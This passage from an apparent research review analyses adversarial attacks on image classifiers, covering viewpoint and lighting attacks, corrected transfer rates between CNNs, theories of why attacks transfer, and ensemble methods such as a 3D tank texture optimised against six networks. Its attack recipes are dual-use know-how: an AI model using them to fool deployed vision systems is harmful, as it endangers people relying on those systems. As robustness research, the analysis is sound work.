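| The same central viewpoint, using the original object | 91% | 88% |

Random viewpoints fooled ResNet-50 54% of the time, far less often than they fooled Inception-v3 in the earlier experiment. The networks and objects differ, but the tighter limits on the camera probably explain much of the gap. They also keep the error rate for random viewpoints low enough for an attack to raise it noticeably. Optimising the viewpoint raised the error rate by about 35 percentage points for both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16's error rate was 6 or 7 points lower for random and optimised viewpoints alike, so it coped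 slightly better with unusual viewpoints in general but was no harder to attack beyond that.

Dong and colleagues then tried eight physical objects. They fitted a radiance field to phone photographs of each, found a harmful viewpoint for ResNet-50, and filmed the object from around that viewpoint. For seven objects, the network misclassified between 81% and 100% of 100 video frames. It labelled a school bus (presumably a toy, since it stood on white paper) as a harmonica. It never misclassified the eighth object, an orange, which looks much the same from every side. Alcorn and colleagues similarly found Inception-v3 far more accurate on ball-like objects. The physical test did not include random viewpoints for comparison, so it does not show how much the search contributed to the errors.

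ViewFool may also underestimate how many harmful viewpoints there are. It models them with a single-peaked distribution, but *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that an object can have several separate regions of high loss.

### Are the poses missing from the training data?

Photographs of buses usually show them upright and from a sensible distance. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that ImageNet therefore contains too few unusual poses for a network to learn from. In their random samples, correct answers clustered around certain rotation angles, while confident errors were spread almost evenly across all angles, as one would expect if the network had learned a few common views. That would also help explain why AlexNet and ResNet-50, trained on the same photographs, failed on nearly all the same poses.

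A second explanation is that networks may be fragile even close to poses they know. Madan and colleagues tested this by removing the bias toward common poses from the training data. Their half a million training pictures included 1,000 random combinations of camera and lighting for each 3D object. Camera positions were spread evenly in every direction, so an upside-down bus was as common as an upright one. Every object had the same plain material and background, so the networks could not rely on either.

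On new pictures from the same range, the CNNs were correct 75% to 82% of the time. On 3D objects they had not seen in training, they were correct 70% to 74% of the time. These figures are far above Inception-v3's 3.09%, but the CNNs had an easier test, with 11 labels instead of 1,000 and the object always fully visible. The comparison still suggests that poses missing from the training data explain much of Inception-v3's failure. Retraining on unusual poses helped less in Alcorn and colleagues' own experiment, mainly improving results on the objects used in the retraining.

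Even after balanced training, the search described earlier fooled ResNet-18 in 71% of cases by moving the camera slightly within the range of the training data. In *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*, Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) argue that this challenges the claim that dataset bias causes such failures. They also report that the findings extend to natural images from ImageNet and Co3D.

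The result rules out a simple version of the bias explanation, in which networks fail only on kinds of view that the training data left out. But balanced data can include every kind of view and still have few examples near any particular one. Covering every combination of two values for each of the camera's ten parameters would take 1,024 views, about as many as each object had. Even if only seven of the parameters matter independently, three values of each would take 2,187 views. The lights add at least eleven more parameters.

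Madan and colleagues' explanation also involves sparsity. They argue that with many parameters, most examples lie close to the true boundary between two classes, and that a network places this boundary slightly wrong because few training examples fall beside it. They tested this on artificial data in which each example was a list of numbers, between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. Networks classified more than 99% of new examples correctly, yet the search found errors near nearly all of them until the training set became very large. Going from 20 numbers per example to 100 increased the data needed almost a hundredfold, and with 500 numbers, 10 million examples were not enough.

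More data alone was not enough, even in this simple problem. When Madan and colleagues retrained one network that had become hard to fool, starting from different random weights, the search succeeded in 99% of cases. They could not directly confirm the boundary explanation for the rendered objects, because the true boundary between, say, a car and a bus is hard to define in a space of pictures.

Their transformers did worse than their CNNs, classifying 58% to 64% of ordinary test pictures correctly. In the ViewFool experiments, however, ViT-B/16 did slightly better than ResNet-50. Transformers usually need more training data than CNNs, which may explain the difference. Neither result shows that one design is better in general.

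### Newer classifiers and vision-language models

Some later networks fail far less often on rotated objects. A large EfficientNet, a CNN trained on 300 million pictures before ImageNet, had an error rate of 14.5% over random rotations. Ollikka and colleagues cite this figure from an earlier comparison of 37 networks by Abbas and Deny, in which the EfficientNet was the strongest freely available model. Inception-v3's error rate was much higher, at 97%, but it was measured on different objects and also includes changes of distance and position.

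Other networks were much weaker. In *ViewFool*, Dong and colleagues tested 40 classifiers on ImageNet-V, a set of 10,000 pictures from viewpoints optimised to fool ResNet-50. Most of the classifiers were correct on 70% to 80% of pictures from natural viewpoints, but the best score on ImageNet-V, from a large transformer, was 49.85%. These scores can't be compared with accuracy on random poses because the viewpoints were chosen to be difficult.

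Ollikka and colleagues also tested *vision-language models*, which process both pictures and text, on 51 upright pictures and 96 rotated ones. Each model chose between the correct label and a wrong one that EfficientNet had rated plausible, so random guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

| Model or group | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
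| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| People with unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |

The rotated pictures were harder than a random sample, because EfficientNet had misclassified 45 of the 96. The five image networks averaged 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong. Weighting these figures by EfficientNet's error rate on random rotations gives an estimated accuracy of about 76%, still well below the networks' accuracy on upright objects. The paper calls the selection "hardly adversarial", since it involved no fine search for bad poses.

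A difference of one or two pictures could account for the gap between Gemini's results and the human ones. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that vision-language models may benefit from considering the picture after reading the two labels, as people can. That would not explain why Claude did so badly, and different training data could also be responsible. Gemini's 97.7% on this two-label test can't be compared directly with Inception-v3's 3.09%.

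Models that handle ordinary rotations fairly well can still fail on poses found by a search. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, cut an object out of a single photograph and reconstruct it in 3D. They then search over its rotation, position and size and blend the result back into the background. Because a distorted picture could cause an error by itself, a second network scores how natural each result looks, and the search favours high scores. In these worst cases, recognition by two vision-language models, OpenCLIP and BLIP-2, fell by 65% to 80%. GPT-4o's performance fell by nearly 50% on captions and questions about the pictures, which test more than naming the object.

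None of these studies repeats the random-pose test of Alcorn and colleagues on a model from 2025 or 2026, so they don't directly show how far the old 97% error rate has fallen. The more recent *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) instead tests how well 12 vision-language models judge an object's rotation between two views. The models averaged 87.8% accuracy at detecting whether the object had turned, but they could not reliably tell how far. The objects turn only around their vertical axis, so the test doesn't include poses such as a bus on its roof.

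## Does a scene that fools one CNN fool others?

Scenes computed to fool one CNN often fool others. The published rates probably overstate how often this happens, because the main tests on classifiers do not account for the unseen network's base error rate.

### Counting only the new errors

An attacker alters scenes until they fool a source network A, then gives the altered scenes to an unseen network B. A sound transfer rate leaves out the scenes that B misclassified before the attack. It is the share of the remaining scenes that B gets wrong afterwards:

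corrected transfer rate = (scenes B had right and now gets wrong) / (scenes B had right)

Suppose 100 altered scenes fool network A, and network B misclassifies 58 of them. The raw transfer rate is 58%. But B misclassified 30 of the 100 scenes before they were altered. If B still gets those 30 wrong, only 28 of its 58 errors are new. B originally classified the other 70 scenes correctly, so the corrected transfer rate is 28/70, or 40%.

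A change designed to fool A can also put B right by accident. If 5 of the 30 old errors disappeared, 33 of the 58 errors would be new and the corrected rate would be 33/70, or 47%. If all 30 disappeared, it would be 58/70, or 83%. The two totals, 30 errors before and 58 after, therefore give only a minimum. With b for B's error rate before the attack and r for its error rate afterwards,

corrected transfer rate ≥ (r − b) / (1 − b)

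For an exact figure, the experimenter has to record B's answer to every scene both before and after the attack.

A simpler correction is to subtract b from r. *Tex3D*, the study of robot-control models, reports transfer between models this way, as the rise above the target model's failure rate without an attack. Subtraction removes the old errors but makes weak networks look harder to fool than they are. If a weak network's error rate goes from 60% to 80% and a strong one's from 10% to 30%, both rise by 20 points, but the weak network has lost at least half of its correct answers, while the strong one may have lost only 22%.

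B might also start to misclassify some scenes after a random change of the same size. If random dents in the 70 scenes made B fail on 7 of them, 10 of the 40 percentage points would not be due to the search on network A. A complete test therefore needs error rates on unaltered, randomly altered and attacked scenes. *Tex3D* reports all three for a model attacked directly on one group of robot tasks. The model failed at 15.6% of the tasks with no change, 24.6% with random noise and 95.8% with the optimised texture.

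A weak attack can also have a high transfer rate, because the rate is calculated only over the scenes that fooled network A. When Zeng and colleagues changed only the illumination, they fooled ResNet-34 on 14.16% of their pictures. Even if 80% of those scenes had also fooled another network, the attack would have fooled both networks on only about 11% of the pictures.

### Five thousand attacks on ResNet

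In the main test with altered light and shape, Liu and colleagues computed 5,000 attacks on a ResNet and tried them on four CNNs not used to compute them: AlexNet, VGG, DenseNet and SqueezeNet, a very small network. Altered lighting fooled the four networks at rates of 43.5% to 81.2%, and altered shape at rates of 40.1% to 71.1%.

Liu and colleagues do not report in the main text or appendices whether the four networks classified the unaltered scenes correctly. They chose cameras and backgrounds that initially gave correct classifications and avoided near-synonymous labels, but they seem to have checked the initial classifications only on ResNet. The table shows what the results would mean if an unseen network had already misclassified 20% or 40% of the scenes before they were altered. The "at least" columns use the formula for the minimum.

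| Unseen network | Lighting: reported | At least, if 20% were wrong before | At least, if 40% were wrong before | Shape: reported | At least, if 20% were wrong before | At least, if 40% were wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.2% | 77% | 69% | 70.3% | 63% | 51% |
| SqueezeNet | 78.6% | 73% | 64% | 71.1% | 64% | 52% |
| VGG | 65.0% | 56% | 42% | 58.9% | 49% | 32% |
| DenseNet | 43.5% | 29% | 6% | 40.1% | 25% | 0% |

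Even if AlexNet and SqueezeNet had misclassified 40% of the unaltered scenes, the attacks would still have changed more than half of their correct answers. The DenseNet results depend much more on this base error rate. If it had also been 40% for DenseNet, the shape attacks might have added no errors.

A base error rate that high seems unlikely for DenseNet, because a scene that one network recognises is usually easier than average for another. Zeng and colleagues' AlexNet misclassified about 26% of all new renderings, but only about 9% (22 of 255) of those picked for ResNet-34's high confidence. However, that AlexNet had trained on similar renderings, and Liu and colleagues required a correct answer from ResNet, not a confident one. The base error rate of their unseen networks may therefore have been higher than 9%, but probably not high enough to account for the results.

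### Do the rates follow the networks' accuracy?

The least accurate networks were the easiest to fool. AlexNet and SqueezeNet perform about equally well on ImageNet photographs, and the title of the SqueezeNet paper includes the phrase "AlexNet-level accuracy". An AlexNet that Alcorn and colleagues retrained with extra poses classified 56.5% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly. VGG is clearly more accurate than either network, and DenseNet is generally more accurate than VGG. Transfer rates fall in the same order for both kinds of attack, except that shape attacks fooled SqueezeNet 0.8 percentage points more often than AlexNet, which is too small a gap to matter.

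This pattern would appear if weak networks made more errors on the unaltered scenes, even if the attacks had no special effect on them. It would also appear if weak networks gave correct answers by smaller margins, so that the same change in lighting or shape overturned more of those answers. Only the second explanation involves extra transfer, and the raw rates can't separate the two.

DenseNet was the hardest of the four networks to fool, even though it shares with ResNet the layer-skipping connections that AlexNet and VGG lack. Similarity to the source network's design may still help an attack transfer, but its effect was too small to outweigh the differences in accuracy.

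Lighting attacks fooled every network more often than shape attacks did, by 3 to 11 points. If both kinds of attack started from the same scenes, errors the networks already made before the attacks would inflate both figures by similar amounts, and lighting attacks would probably still have the higher rate. But Liu and colleagues did not match the size of the lighting changes to that of the shape changes, and very dim light could fool any network, regardless of which one the attacker used in the search.

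Shape attacks fooled the unseen networks at least 40% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the same paper tested single-view attacks from a moved camera. This is partly because moving the camera changes the picture that the attack was designed to produce, while switching networks does not. Some of the gap may also come from how errors were counted, since the viewpoint test excluded mistakes made before the attack and the network test may not have.

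### Poses on which AlexNet fails anyway

Alcorn and colleagues report much higher transfer rates. For each of their 30 objects, they took 1,350 random poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a probability of at least 0.9 and tested them on AlexNet and ResNet-50. For the median object, AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%.

AlexNet's 99.9% error rate on poses that fool Inception-v3 is weak evidence of transfer. In a separate retraining experiment in the same paper, an ordinary pretrained AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses of these objects. Choosing poses that fool Inception-v3 therefore raised AlexNet's error rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

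The correction formula is unreliable when error rates are this close to 100%. From error rates of 99.67% and 99.9%, it gives a minimum corrected rate of 70%, but that figure depends on about three poses in every thousand. It would be 55% if the rounded 99.9% were really 99.85%, and 85% if it were 99.95%. The formula also assumes the same scenes before and after an attack, whereas these two error rates come from different samples of poses.

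A more useful question is whether AlexNet does any better on the poses that Inception-v3 gets right. The paper does not report this, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Inception-v3 is right on 3.09% of random poses and wrong on 96.91%, while AlexNet is wrong on 99.67%. Even if AlexNet fails on every pose that Inception-v3 gets wrong, it must also fail on another 2.76% of all poses, which is about 89% of those that Inception-v3 gets right. This estimate is crude because the published figures are medians over objects, but it suggests that AlexNet fails on most poses whether or not Inception-v3 does.

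There is no matching base error rate for ResNet-50. If ResNet-50's were close to Inception-v3's 97%, selecting the poses would have raised its error rate by two or three points.

Because the poses were random, the experiment measures whether networks share natural failures, not whether a pose optimised against one network would also fool another.

Alcorn and colleagues had a better control in their test of YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection of photographs, MS COCO. They used the 13 objects that YOLOv3 recognised well in ordinary views. YOLOv3 was wrong on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, compared with about 19% of random poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.9.

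This gap of 57 points is good evidence that the two networks perform poorly on many of the same poses, despite their different training data and tasks. The effect varied a lot between objects. YOLOv3's accuracy fell from 60% to 0.3% on the school bus, but only from 83% to 67% on the umbrella.

Distance may explain the gap, since Inception-v3 did best on objects close to the camera. Comparing poses at equal distances would show how much of the gap remains.

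### When networks make the same mistake

Two networks that misclassify the same image may do so for unrelated reasons, but if they give it the same wrong label, such as calling an upside-down bus a safety pin, they are more likely to be responding to the same thing in the picture. Alcorn and colleagues found that 10.1% of AlexNet's wrong labels and 27.7% of ResNet-50's were identical to Inception-v3's. These figures distinguish AlexNet from ResNet-50 better than their error rates, which are both above 99%.

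To interpret them, we need to know how often the labels would match by chance. With 999 wrong labels, all equally common, two unrelated errors would match 0.1% of the time. But networks use some labels far more than others. For a given object, let a_k be the share of the first network's errors that have label k, and b_k the share of the second network's. If the choices are otherwise unrelated,

chance agreement = Σ_k a_k b_k

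Suppose that two networks give only three wrong labels for a bus. The first gives "fireboat" in 50% of its errors, "snowplough" in 30% and "safety pin" in 20%. The second gives the same labels in 40%, 40% and 20% of its errors. Their chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 36%. This is how often they would give the same wrong label, when both are wrong, if their labels for any given pose were statistically independent.

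The paper does not give the label frequencies for this calculation. To agree 10.1% of the time by chance, two networks with identical preferences would need errors as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over only ten labels. For 27.7%, they would need to be as concentrated as if spread evenly over fewer than four. This seems unlikely, because Inception-v3 gave a typical object 240 different wrong labels with a probability of at least 0.7, but it is possible if most of those labels were rare.

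AlexNet's 10.1% needs more caution. The pretrained AlexNet gave a wrong label a probability above 0.7 in 87.8% of random poses. Many of these pictures probably show a small object on a plain grey background, and AlexNet may usually give such pictures one of a few labels. If Inception-v3 often gives them the same labels, the background and the object's size could explain many of the matches.

A simple way to estimate how often the networks' labels match by chance would be to shuffle the poses. For each pose of an object, the experimenter would compare Inception-v3's label with AlexNet's label for a different pose of the same object, chosen at random from those at a similar distance. If 1% of the labels matched, both published figures would be strong evidence of shared errors, but if 10% matched, only ResNet-50's figure would be.

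Networks may agree on a wrong label well above chance simply because an object in a strange pose can look like something else. Alcorn and colleagues used AlexNet's internal features to find the ImageNet validation photographs closest to some misclassified poses. The nearest photographs sometimes belonged to the class that Inception-v3 had wrongly chosen. These examples suggest that some identical errors come from visible resemblance, as when a bus at an odd angle has the outline of another object. But Alcorn and colleagues describe the examples as cherry-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

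### Two networks attacked separately

The combined scene attacks of Zeng and colleagues fooled AlexNet on about 94% of their 233 pictures and ResNet-34 on about 95%, so at least 89% of the pictures must have had a misleading version for each network. But the researchers searched for each network's versions separately, and they do not report testing them on the other network.

Two networks can both be easy to fool even if no attack on one fools the other. For example, slightly darkening a school bus's roof might make one network classify it as a minivan, while slightly brightening the roof might make another classify it as an ambulance. Both networks are sensitive to the roof's brightness, but darkening it would only increase the second network's confidence that the image shows a school bus.

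Xiao and colleagues also attacked DenseNet and Inception-v3 separately, and they tested transfer only to another renderer. Their results show that small dents and colour changes can fool each network, but not whether the same changes fool both.

Their material would suit a transfer test well, however. Both networks classified every scene correctly before the attack, so the raw transfer rate needs no correction for baseline errors. The experimenters would only have had to give the finished pictures to the other network. Zeng and colleagues' 233 pictures have the same advantage.

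Huang and colleagues are pessimistic about whether targeted attacks transfer. Reviewing earlier work, they write that the shape attack of Xiao and colleagues fails to produce targeted attacks that do. They also argue that directly changing a mesh's colours leads to overfitting, where the result fits the source network too closely to fool others. Untargeted attacks are easier because the second network can give any wrong label.

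### Do pixel attacks transfer more easily?

Scene attacks could plausibly transfer between networks better or worse than pixel attacks. A change of light alters the shading across a whole side of the bus, and different networks might well respond similarly to such a broad change, whereas a pixel attack can use fine patterns that matter to one network and have little effect on another. But a pixel attack can target any weakness that two networks share, while a scene attack can exploit only those that some change of light or shape affects.

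None of the four scene-attack papers discussed so far, by Liu, Alcorn, Zeng, Xiao and their respective colleagues, compares pixel attacks with scene attacks across networks on the same scenes. Zeng and colleagues came closest, since they attacked the same pictures in both ways. In their review of pixel attacks, they write that fooling an unknown network is much harder than fooling a known one, and that summing the changes computed on several known networks is an effective way to fool an unknown one.

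Szegedy and colleagues measured 20.3% for pixel attacks on handwritten digits, and the figure for lighting attacks on AlexNet is 81.2%. The two tests used different pictures, labels and networks, so these figures don't show that scene attacks transfer four times as well.

Even transfer rates for pixel attacks between ResNet, VGG and DenseNet would not be directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues. Pixel attacks usually have a tight limit on the size of the change. Liu and colleagues mention no such limit for their transfer test, and in some of their example pictures, altering the light or shape changes the most-affected pixel by 82% of the full range. A change that large is more likely to disturb other networks. Pixel attacks also often start from photographs, which the unseen network may recognise more reliably than renderings.

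The 233 pictures of Zeng and colleagues would allow a fair comparison:

1. Compute a pixel attack and a combined scene attack on ResNet-34 for each picture, and keep the pictures on which both succeed.
2. Enlarge the pixel changes until both attacks alter the picture by the same amount. On average, this would mean making the pixel changes about three times as large.
3. Give both versions to AlexNet, which classified all the original pictures correctly, and count its errors.
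4. Repeat the test with random pixel noise and random scene changes that alter the picture by the same amount.

Step 2 gives the pixel attack an advantage by making it about three times as strong as it needs to be to fool ResNet-34, while the scene attack is only just strong enough. The experimenter should therefore also test the original, smaller pixel changes. If scene attacks fooled AlexNet more often than the smaller pixel changes did, the size of the change could explain their lead, unless they also did better than the larger pixel changes.

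### Tests with newer networks

Most of the networks above date from 2012 to 2017. ConvNeXt, a CNN from 2022, borrows several design choices from transformers, so it helps test whether older results still apply. *AdvScene* (2026) tests it alongside ResNet-50 and a transformer, ViT-B/16, using flat adversarial patches placed in 3D scenes reconstructed from photographs. For each scene, the attacker computes one patch from a single viewpoint. *AdvScene* then renders the scene from many other angles and distances and under other conditions, 2,457 views in all.

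*AdvScene* renders each scene with and without the patch to separate the attack's effect from errors caused by an awkward view. In untargeted attacks on all three networks, the effect was strongest near the original angle and distance and fell at large offsets. ConvNeXt is vulnerable to this kind of attack, and the attack depends on viewpoint in the same way as it does for ResNet-50. But this similarity does not show that a patch designed for one network would work on the others.

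*VIPA* tests an attack on three classifiers, ConvNeXt v2, Inception-v3 and a transformer. A projector shines a misleading pattern onto a wardrobe, and a camera photographs the wardrobe from 20 randomly chosen viewpoints. One version of the attack produces a single pattern for all three classifiers, and another produces a separate pattern for each. In the untargeted test, any label except "wardrobe" counts as a success, and in the targeted test only "barrel" does.

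A shared pattern that fooled all three classifiers would prove that one physical scene can mislead both an old and a new CNN. This would be a weaker result than transfer if the search used all three classifiers, because none of them would then be an unseen network. Comparing the shared pattern with separate patterns for each classifier is still useful, since it can show how much an attacker's success rate drops when one pattern is used for all of them.

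*Beyond the Patch* tests unseen CNNs more directly, although its networks control robots. It computes the surface pattern of a 3D object using a controller that processes camera images with ResNet-18, then tries the object on controllers that use Inception-v3, VGG-16 or ResNet-34. It describes the success rates as "relatively high". This is recent evidence that a 3D attack can transfer between families of CNNs, but all four designs are about a decade old. Comparing these results with those for classifiers would also require knowing how often each controller fails with an ordinary object in the same place.

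## What makes an attack transfer between networks?

The search for an attack uses only the source network, so the attack's success on an unseen network must come from something the two networks share. They may have learned the same features from their training images, drawn nearly the same boundaries between labels, or lacked the same kinds of view in training. Similar designs may also give them the same weakness. The main tests of the first two explanations used pixel attacks, so applying their results to altered scenes is an inference.

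### Fragile clues in the training data

A classifier trained for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these patterns are real clues that a small change can reverse. Suppose the label y is +1 for a bus and −1 for a van. A *feature* f turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Its usefulness is the average

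E[ y f(x) ]

Its robust usefulness is the average that remains after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every picture:

E[ min over δ of y f(x + δ) ]

Suppose one feature measures the length of the vehicle and has a usefulness of 0.8, and another measures a faint pattern in the paint and has a usefulness of 0.6. If the attacker can shift the first by at most 0.1 and the second by at most 1.0, their robust usefulness is 0.7 and −0.4, respectively. The paint pattern helps classify ordinary pictures, but under attack it points to the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature *non-robust*. Two networks trained on similar pictures will probably both use it, and a change that reverses it will then mislead both.

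To test whether these clues are real, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, so that an ordinary network gave each one a chosen wrong label. They then recorded that label as the correct one, so the new training set looked mislabelled to a person. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, a new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. When every category had one fixed wrong label, which made the visible clues consistently misleading, accuracy was still 43.7%.

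They then tested transfer by training five network designs on the fixed-label set, which was made with a ResNet-50, and measuring each one's accuracy on ordinary pictures. Attacks on ResNet-50 most often fooled the normally trained versions of the designs that had learned most from its fragile clues. This correlation rests on only five designs, and a general similarity to ResNet-50 could also produce it. But they also cite supporting evidence from Nakkiran, who built pixel changes designed not to transfer. A network could not learn a good classifier from those changes.

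The definition allows any kind of change, so δ could be a dent or a new lamp. A network might recognise buses partly by the shadow under the bumper, and a lamp near the ground would remove that clue for every network that uses it. But the experiments changed only pixels.

Networks can learn similar features from different training pictures. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of adversarial example research, shows that two linear classifiers trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s learned similar weights, and so have similar adversarial examples. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) tests attacks computed on ImageNet networks against networks trained on other image collections. With four source networks, three versions of the attack left accuracy at 18% to 35% on photographs of birds, but at 82% to 89% on photographs of house numbers. Birds may have been harder to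 classify even without the attack, but the difference would also be expected if the attack reversed features that house numbers lack.

### Boundaries that lie close together

The *decision boundary* of a network is the set of pictures at which its label changes. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how far apart the boundaries of different classifiers are. From a picture x they moved in a straight line along a direction d of length 1 and recorded the distance at which classifier f changed its label:

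D(f) = the smallest ε > 0 for which f(x + εd) ≠ f(x)

The gap between two classifiers' boundaries in that direction is |D(f₁) − D(f₂)|. On handwritten digits and a malware dataset, this gap was usually smaller than the distance from the input to either boundary. This held for directions an attack would choose, directions towards a real example of another class, and random directions.

One pair of digit classifiers shows why this leads to transfer. In the attack direction, the source network changed its label at an average distance of 1.64, and the average gap between its boundary and the second network's was 0.63, even though the second network had been adversarially trained to resist such attacks. A change of length 2.27 should therefore usually be enough to fool both networks, and the attacks were longer than that, at 5. This is a large change, which would move each of a digit's 784 pixels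 by about 0.18 of the full range if spread evenly.

Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many mutually perpendicular directions mislead a network. If the loss rises roughly in a straight line, and the permitted change can raise it m times as much as needed to change the label, up to m² perpendicular directions will work. For two simple networks that classify digits, they found about 44 directions that misled the source network, of which 25 also fooled the other. For two CNNs, they found about 15, of which only 2 transferred.

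The number of directions also cannot exceed the number of values the attacker controls. A pose attack with six parameters has at most six perpendicular directions, and a lighting attack with 147 coefficients has at most 147. If two networks are more likely to share a weakness when each has many, attacks with few parameters may be less likely to find a shared weakness. No scene experiment described so far tests this.

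*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016; not the group behind the lighting attacks) compared five large CNNs (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on 100 ImageNet photographs that all five classified correctly. The gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, so the quickest way to fool one is not the quickest way to fool another. Yet in a plot for a single photograph, of an anemone fish, the networks' decision boundaries nearly coincided along VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. Both findings can hold because a direction that is far from the best for fooling a network can still cross its boundary if the attacker goes far enough.

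The size of the change affects transfer. The smallest attacks, with an average change of under 2 steps on the 0–255 scale, fooled the source network but transferred poorly. At about 23 steps, untargeted attacks fooled an unseen network 61% to 95% of the time. All five networks had classified the originals correctly, so these rates don't include errors the networks were already making. Random noise fooled them much less often. Targeted attacks of similar size produced the chosen label on an unseen network at most 4% of the time.

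Close boundaries do not fully explain transfer. *TREND* (2020) reports the objection that transfer is asymmetric, while the gap between two boundaries is the same in both directions. In results from Liu, Chen and colleagues, attacks on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet 89% of the time, but attacks on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 only 61% of the time.

Transfer can be somewhat asymmetric even when two networks' decision boundaries are close. If the networks change their labels at distances of 1 and 3 in the same direction, an attack that stops at 1.1 fools only the first, while one that stops at 3.1 fools both. The attacks on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet were about equally large, so the asymmetry between those two networks more likely comes from the attacks' directions.

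Tramèr and colleagues also built a variant of the digit task in which two kinds of classifier were each easy to fool but attacks did not transfer between them, which shows that shared vulnerability is not enough for transfer. In 2023, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* still described the relations between different models' boundaries as rarely studied. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measures how the distance to the boundary grows as a search moves from the nearest boundary point to additional directions. The distance rises smoothly, which supports the idea of a broad region of misleading images. Transfer also depends on how much of that region another network shares.

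### Missing views and similar designs

Alcorn and colleagues suggested that gaps in the training pictures are one cause of failures on unusual poses. Such gaps would also make those failures transfer, because networks that share training photographs were trained without the same views.

There is only indirect evidence that attacks transfer because networks share gaps in their training data. YOLOv3 shared many of Inception-v3's failures despite being trained on different photographs, but both training sets probably favour upright objects. Madan and colleagues found failures even after balanced training, which suggests that gaps do not explain every failure. A direct test would train one network without views from below and another without views from behind. If shared gaps cause transfer, poses that fool the first should often leave the second unaffected.

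CNNs also share design features. In *Transferable 3D Adversarial Textures using End-to-end Optimization*, Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) cite Azulay and Weiss's work on small image transformations and note that small shifts of the camera or the object often fool CNNs. This sensitivity could make many CNNs unstable under the same camera movement, but it does not explain why they would all give the same wrong label.

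A shared design isn't necessary for transfer either. Tramèr and colleagues found that a neural network's decision boundaries lay close to those of two much simpler kinds of classifier. In the untargeted tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues, attacks computed on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than attacks computed on the two larger ResNets did.

### Attacking several networks at once

Whatever the cause of transfer, an attack that fools several networks is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one. Liu, Chen and colleagues used this idea to compute *ensemble attacks*. For k source networks, let pᵢ be the probability that network i gives to the target label and αᵢ its weight. Apart from a penalty on the size of the change, the attack minimises

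−log( α₁p₁ + … + α_k p_k )

They held out each of their five networks in turn and attacked the other four. The held-out ResNets gave the attacker's target label for 38% to 46% of the pictures, VGG-16 for 24% and GoogLeNet for 11%. With a single source network, the rate had never exceeded 4%, even when they allowed larger changes. Similar design seems to matter more here than in the untargeted tests, because each held-out ResNet had two other ResNets among its four sources, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no similarly designed network among theirs.

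Untargeted ensemble attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time on the held-out network, with smaller changes than the single-source attacks. The ensemble also helped against Clarifai, a commercial classifier with unknown training data and its own labels. The researchers judged that 18% of the ensemble's targeted pictures received a label close to the target, compared with 2% when VGG-16 was the only source.

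With this formula, the search can neglect one network. If two networks with equal weights give the target probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the loss is 0.79. If both give 0.45, the loss is slightly higher, at 0.80. Liu, Chen and colleagues observed that some pictures failed even on networks in the ensemble, and remarked that nothing in the search directly forces each network to give the target label. Averaging the networks' separate losses avoids this problem, because the lopsided result then has a loss of 2.36, while the balanced one still has a loss of 0.80.

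Later pixel attacks combined ensembles with other techniques. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports an average success rate of 82% against eight defences, using four ordinary source networks. Such a figure depends heavily on the test. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of attacks transfer, depending on the source, target and dataset.

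### A tank painted against six networks

Pestana and colleagues applied the ensemble idea to the surface of a 3D object. Their search has four steps.

1. A differentiable renderer draws the object, a tank in the main experiment, from several viewpoints.
2. The program adds backgrounds, or leaves them out in one version.
3. Six classifiers each compute a loss for the target label, and the program averages the six losses. It adds a small penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, which smooths the result.
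4. The gradient passes back through the renderer and changes the texture.

Two of the six classifiers were ordinary networks, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3. The other four were ResNets that had undergone *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from correctly labelled pictures altered by pixel attacks. Such networks rely less on fragile features, so a change that fools them tends to contain visible features of the target. Pestana and colleagues expected ordinary networks to recognise those visible features too. One possible reason is that fragile features rest on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, as *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues.

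They made six textures, each with a different target label, such as "ostrich" or "banana", and rendered each from 8 viewpoints against 21 backgrounds. The table shows how often 18 ImageNet networks still classified the images as "tank". The last column gives the minimum corrected transfer rate, which is the share of originally correct classifications that the textures must have made incorrect.

| Network | Correct, original tank | Correct, altered tank | Minimum corrected rate |
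|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (source) | 81.5% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Inception-v3 (source) | 85.7% | 7.5% | 91.2% |
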